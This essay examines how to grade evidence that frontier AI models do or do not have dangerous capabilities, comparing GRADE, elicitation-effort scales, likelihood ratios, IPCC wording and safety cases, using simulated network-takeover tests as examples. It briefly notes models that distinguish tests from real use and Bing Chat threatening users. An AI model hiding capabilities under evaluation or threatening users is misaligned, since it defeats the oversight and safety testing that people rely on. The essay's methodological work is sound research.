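In 2019 IARC, the cancer agency, dropped its category for absence, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". In several decades and more than 1,000 evaluations, its panels had put only one substance there, caprolactam, which is used to make nylon. The agency moved it to "not classifiable". Panels can still record evidence that suggests a lack of carcinogenicity, but only for the cancers, exposure levels and follow-up times studied, and the agency notes in its rules that nobody can ever exclude a very small risk. AI developers who announce that a model is below a threshold could easily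 adopt the same wording.

### Why the rating ages

A drug's effect on a given kind of patient stays roughly the same, so a new trial usually refines an old estimate. A model with fixed weights doesn't change either, but people keep developing new setups for using it. Each new setup could disprove a claim that the model lacks a capability, while established claims that it has one still stand.

Falling prices, like new methods, can make a finding of absence false. Suppose an assessor finds that Mythos Preview can't complete The Last Ones for an attacker who can afford 10 million tokens per attempt, which was too few for any model AISI had tested. If the price of tokens then falls tenfold, the same attacker can afford 100 million, which was enough for Mythos Preview to succeed. The claim is now false if the assessor wrote the limit in dollars, even though neither the model nor the attacker has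 changed.

An assessor can discount an absence claim as it ages, as epidemiologists discount an old survey by the chance that a disease has since arrived. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a bounded absence claim is true today, and each month brings a 3% chance that a new method makes it false. After a year the probability is 0.9 × 0.97¹², or about 62%. If a decision requires at least 80%, the rating needs a review in just under four months. The 3% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. Open Philanthropy's list of open questions included which advances in elicitation should trigger a new evaluation and how anyone would know they had happened.

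Some triggers are obvious even without a measured rate, such as a new scaffold that raises scores on related tasks, theft of the weights, a sharp fall in price, or a demonstration by a similar model. A change to the threshold also matters. Anthropic updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in its August 2026 report, so anyone comparing findings from before and after has to check which version each one used.

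The consequences of an expired rating depend on how the developer released the model. If customers use it through the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it when the absence claim fails. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, because other people already have copies. An absence claim for such a model has to hold for as long as anyone might use it, including against methods not yet invented.

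## How could one assessment grade both kinds of claim?

An assessment of a single hazard often has to cover several kinds of claim at once. An assessor writing about The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, might want to publish four:

- a model can complete the simulated attack
- it does so in about a third of attempts
- an earlier model cannot
- criminals gain from it

Three recorded takeovers by Claude Mythos Preview support the claim that a model can complete the attack, but nobody has measured whether criminals benefit. One overall grade for the hazard would hide that difference in evidence. To show it, the assessor could stretch GRADE to fit all four claims, give each kind of claim its own scale, report likelihood ratios, or borrow the wording that climate scientists use.

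### GRADE with the threshold at no effect

The least disruptive choice is to keep GRADE and ask whether the model raises the chance of a takeover above zero. Three verified takeovers then receive a high certainty rating. Health officials already know GRADE's four levels, and reviewers have two decades of guidance on assigning them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites GRADE as an example of how more mature fields decide which evidence is credible enough for policy.

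This choice works badly for the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts. If "little or no" ability means a success rate below 5%, the reviewer would rate down for imprecision after ten failures but not after 100, even if every attempt had used the same poor scaffold. The reviewer could still rate down for indirectness, but GRADE has no rule for how much a better scaffold might change the result. A reviewer who didn't rate down would give "high certainty" both to a takeover that testers recorded and to a run of failures that a new scaffold could reverse.

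### A separate scale for each kind of claim

An assessor could instead grade existence claims by how well someone has verified them, grade absence claims by how hard the testers tried, and keep GRADE for success rates and effect estimates. Each new scale would probably need only three levels.

| Level | Existence claim: verification status | Absence claim: elicitation effort |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Verified: people independent of the developer have checked the full record and excluded help, cheating, leaked answers and scoring errors | Extensive: several scaffolds, fine-tuning, budgets raised until scores levelled off, and many positive controls detected |
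| Middle | Partly verified: a record exists, but a rival explanation remains open | Moderate: several scaffolds and budgets, and at least one positive control detected |
| Bottom | Reported: outsiders have only the developer's description | Limited: a single scaffold or a single budget |

Anthropic's claim that Claude discovered an enzyme system would be rated "partly verified", because outsiders can't yet check whether the model had access to a biologist's unpublished drafts.

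On these scales, only new evidence that bears on the claim changes its grade. Another hundred failures would not change the grade of a verified takeover, and a hundred failures with the same scaffold would not raise the effort rating from "limited" to "moderate".

One drawback is that the document then has three scales, and readers may assume that "moderate" effort and "moderate" certainty mean the same thing. Effort is also only a stand-in for sensitivity, since testers can work for months with methods that never bring out the capability. Nobody has tested whether two assessors would assign the same levels. An assessor who wants a better grade could also get one by rewording the claim from "the model usually does this" to "the model can do this".

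A grade should also appear with its context. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasive ability "Medium". The model's text had only marginally crossed the threshold from low risk, and its voice had stayed low risk. Samadi argues that readers should be able to see what testers evaluated, what they compared it with, how the threshold was defined, whether safeguards were on, and what remains uncertain.

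### Likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios put successes and failures on one scale. Suppose a capable model takes over the network in 30% of attempts and the test falsely reports a takeover in 0.1%. One recorded takeover is then 300 times as probable if the model is capable as if it is not.

Readers who start with different opinions can each apply that ratio to their own prior, and they can multiply the ratios from independent tests. They can't do either with GRADE or the separate scales.

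However, the ratio for a null result depends heavily on what the assessor assumes. If Claude Opus 4.6 were as good at the attack as Mythos Preview appeared to be, succeeding 30% of the time, its chance of failing ten times in a row would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten failures are strong evidence against its being that good. If its true rate were 5%, it would fail all ten about 60% of the time, so the failures are almost no evidence against a 5% rate. If the assessor assumes a 30% success rate but thinks there is only a 70% chance that the setup could bring out the capability, the 3% rises to 32%. The same ten failures can therefore give a ratio of 0.03, 0.32 or 0.6.

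Publishing any one of these figures alone would suggest more precision than the evidence has. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which applies to AI a method used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of a harm in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the assumptions behind each choice. An assessor could publish likelihood ratios the same way. Order-of-magnitude bands would still not settle the case of Opus 4.6, because the ten failures are between about 2 and 35 times as probable if it lacks the capability as if it has it, and that range spans two bands.

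Ratios also suit some claims better than others. A ratio compares two stated hypotheses, so a claim of success in "about a third of attempts" has no single ratio. Three successes in ten attempts are about six times as probable at a true rate of 30% as at 60%, but only 1.3 times as probable as at 20%. An interval shows more simply which rates fit the result.

### Statements of fact and calibrated terms

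The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has to report findings that range from near certainty to guesswork. Its authors worked from the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

The rules give authors two vocabularies. "Confidence" has five levels, from very low to very high, and reflects both the evidence and how far experts agree about it. It is not a probability. "Likelihood" is one, and each term has a range:

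| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow authors to use neither vocabulary and state a finding as fact where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. The panel's fifth report did this, according to GreenFacts, a site that summarises scientific reports.

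This option suits a verified demonstration, such as "Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026", which needs no confidence level. Under the guidance, authors who know the direction of a change but not its size should assign confidence to the direction and explain why they don't expect the opposite. An assessor could similarly state that the model can complete the attack and then discuss separately how often it does.

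The likelihood terms are not much help for that rate. If the assessor starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, 3 successes in 10 attempts give about a 54% probability that the true rate is between 20% and 40%, for which the calibrated term is "about as likely as not". Under the guidance, a numerical range is preferable when authors have enough information for one, and here the interval of 7% to 65% is clearer.

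Agreement is harder to use. Bommasani, who otherwise admires the IPCC, acknowledges the criticism that its search for consensus favours outcomes with numerical estimates and can play down extreme ones. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A confidence scale that rewards agreement would therefore give its lowest ratings to claims about those risks, which are the claims that matter most. A demonstration shouldn't need agreement, because one sound record is enough to show that a capability exists, even if most experts had predicted failure.

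Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the group discusses it. They also let authors assign different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, so the same confidence term may not always reflect the same evidence and agreement.

The IPCC's pace would be too slow for AI. It has produced six main reports in 37 years, whereas a later version of Mythos Preview overturned the null result on the Cooling Tower simulation within weeks. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first report on 1 July 2026, has to report every year, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. Even then, a finding of absence can go out of date before the next report.

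The separate scales seem to be the best basis for an AI assessment, because they stop many failures from counting as proof. They work better combined with the climate panel's rule that the assessor should state a verified claim as a plain fact.

### Grading the whole argument

The alternatives so far grade claims one at a time. Safety engineers more often grade a whole argument, including the steps that connect the evidence to the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on the inability argument by Goemans and colleagues in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025).

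A claim is separate from the confidence in it. "It will be sunny all day tomorrow" is a claim, and if such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, confidence in it is 95%. A developer can therefore make a strong claim with less confidence, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", or a weaker claim with more confidence, such as "the chance of damage above a stated sum is at most 1%".

Even for a seven-part fragment of the argument, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to get 95% overall, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They expect high overall confidence to be harder to reach for a full safety case, and think 99.3% would be especially hard to reach on judgements about uncertain future events.

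An existence claim rests on a shorter argument than an inability claim. Suppose it has four parts: the transcript is genuine, nobody helped the model, the answer had not leaked, and the scoring was correct. If the assessor is 99% confident in each part and the errors are independent, confidence in the conclusion is about 96%. The 99% figures are also easier to justify because the assessor can check most of the parts by reading a record, whereas an inability argument depends partly on what attackers will try next year.

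Barrett and colleagues note that making several different arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. For absence claims, though, the arguments often share an assumption, such as that elicitation was adequate, and would all fail if that assumption were false.

So that outsiders could reproduce their estimates, they replaced human experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, read one another's reasoning and revise. Rerunning such a panel shows whether its estimate is stable but not whether it is correct, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Their advice to have outsiders look for flaws in the argument seems more useful. They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but the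 process improved the safety case. For an absence claim that people will rely on, an assessor could publish such a safety case alongside the grade for elicitation effort.

### How the International AI Safety Report words its findings

The best-known attempt to cover all these kinds of claim in one document is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bommasani considered the previous edition the best synthesis of evidence for AI policy. He notes that its authors chose sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods and limits, and didn't require peer review.

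The list of key developments at the front uses ordinary words instead of ratings. Some successes appear as plain facts, much as in the climate reports, such as that leading systems "achieved gold-medal performance" on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Other sentences make claims about success rates without giving the rates, such as that AI agents "can now reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour.

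Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This careful wording for null results avoids treating a failure to find something as proof of absence. But a reader can't tell from it whether testers searched hard and were left with a small doubt or barely searched at all. An elicitation grade would supply that information. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

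According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the cyber chapter makes a stronger claim, that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. It cites observed weaknesses, including agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors. These observations make the chapter better evidence than a null result alone.

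The report came out in February 2026. Mythos Preview's takeovers two months later were consistent with the report's "cannot reliably" but not with the "cannot" that many readers would have remembered. By December, two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run against the harder Zero Energy network. The claim would have stayed accurate for longer if it had specified a date, a budget and a type of network.

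### One hazard, four grades

The table illustrates how the separate scales could work, with a verified claim stated as a fact. The grades are not an official assessment.

| Claim (illustration) | Evidence | Scale and grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can complete the simulated attack | Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10 | Verification status: **verified**, if AISI's logs pass the checks. Printed as a fact | Proof that help, a leaked solution or a scoring error explains every success. More failures would change nothing |
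| It does so in about a third of attempts (20–40%) | The April version's 3 successes in 10, with an interval of 7–65% | GRADE: **low**, down two levels for imprecision | About 100 attempts with a similar rate would raise it. A different token budget would need a new claim |
| An earlier model cannot | Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 10 attempts and completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview succeeded in the same test | Elicitation effort: **limited** | Failures with better scaffolds, larger budgets and fine-tuning would raise it. One verified success would end the claim |
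| Criminals gain from it | AISI's tests had no people in them and no comparison group. Criminals use AI, but how much it helps them is unmeasured | GRADE: **very low** | A trial comparing attackers with and without the model on practice networks, or good data on real break-ins |

According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for Bengio's report, criminals "actively use" general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. This doesn't show that they gain from it, since a criminal may use a model for work that an older tool did equally well. The same report could not say, for lack of data, whether AI has so far helped attackers more than defenders, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

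If the assessor used the lowest of the four grades for the hazard, the result would be "very low" and would not reflect the recorded takeovers. If the assessor used the highest, readers would think somebody had verified the harm to companies.

When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that an assessment rate the cause and the effect separately, especially if the consequences are serious. An assessor could state with moderate certainty that criminals could take over a small, poorly defended network if they had an unrestricted copy of Mythos Preview and were already inside the network. The assessor would separately rate how likely criminals are to obtain such a copy. These two ratings would be more useful to someone planning defences than a single rating of "very low".

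### What should follow from a low rating?

Some researchers and politicians argue that weak evidence is a reason to hold back on regulating AI. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argues that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of the risks that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They warn that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom of California used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

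Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring a very high standard of evidence makes that evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. They also point to tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They object that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that the 2024 article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

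Casper and colleagues are most persuasive about harms that have never happened. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 28%. Treating that record as proof of safety was the same mistake as treating ten failed attacks as proof that a model is harmless.

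The two sides are partly discussing different rules. Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. The 2024 article's high standard applies to highly committal policy, so someone could accept both positions.

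They are also relying on different kinds of claim. Casado's marginal risk is an effect estimate of how much more harm people do with AI than without it. Evidence for that estimate will stay weak for a long time, as the illustration's "very low" rating suggests, and in the worst cases it would arrive only after the harm. A capability can be demonstrated before anyone misuses it. A lawmaker who says there is "no evidence" may mean that nobody has measured an effect, while an opponent is thinking of a recorded takeover.

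It is reasonable to demand an effect estimate when a rule is burdensome. A single jailbreak seems to have prompted the US directive of June 2026 against two Anthropic models. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak, the directive imposed a heavy burden and prevented little harm. Justifying the directive required evidence of what it would prevent, and the jailbreak was only evidence of what the models could do.

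Less burdensome rules can rest on a demonstration that a capability exists. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, defends if-then commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance to have stated protections in place if a model has a stated capability. It proposes that governments require companies to make and keep such commitments, without yet dictating their content. This approach doesn't depend on agreeing when a dangerous capability will arrive or on anyone having used it. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that don't work and late action may leave people exposed.

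An if-then commitment is weakest when a test doesn't trigger it. Transformer argues that development can continue unhindered if dangerous capabilities never appear. But they may fail to appear because testers used a poor scaffold or a small budget. Samadi notes that OpenAI's framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, which partly guards against this problem. When OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, it tightened controls before it had a demonstration of that capability.

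The same weakness affects the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. They consider the burden of some extra paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks, which is fair for registering a model. But a required risk assessment can do harm if it gives false reassurance. If a law required only that developers test their models and publish the outcomes, a developer could comply by reporting ten failures with one scaffold. The law would also need to make developers report the scaffolds, budgets and positive controls behind every null result.
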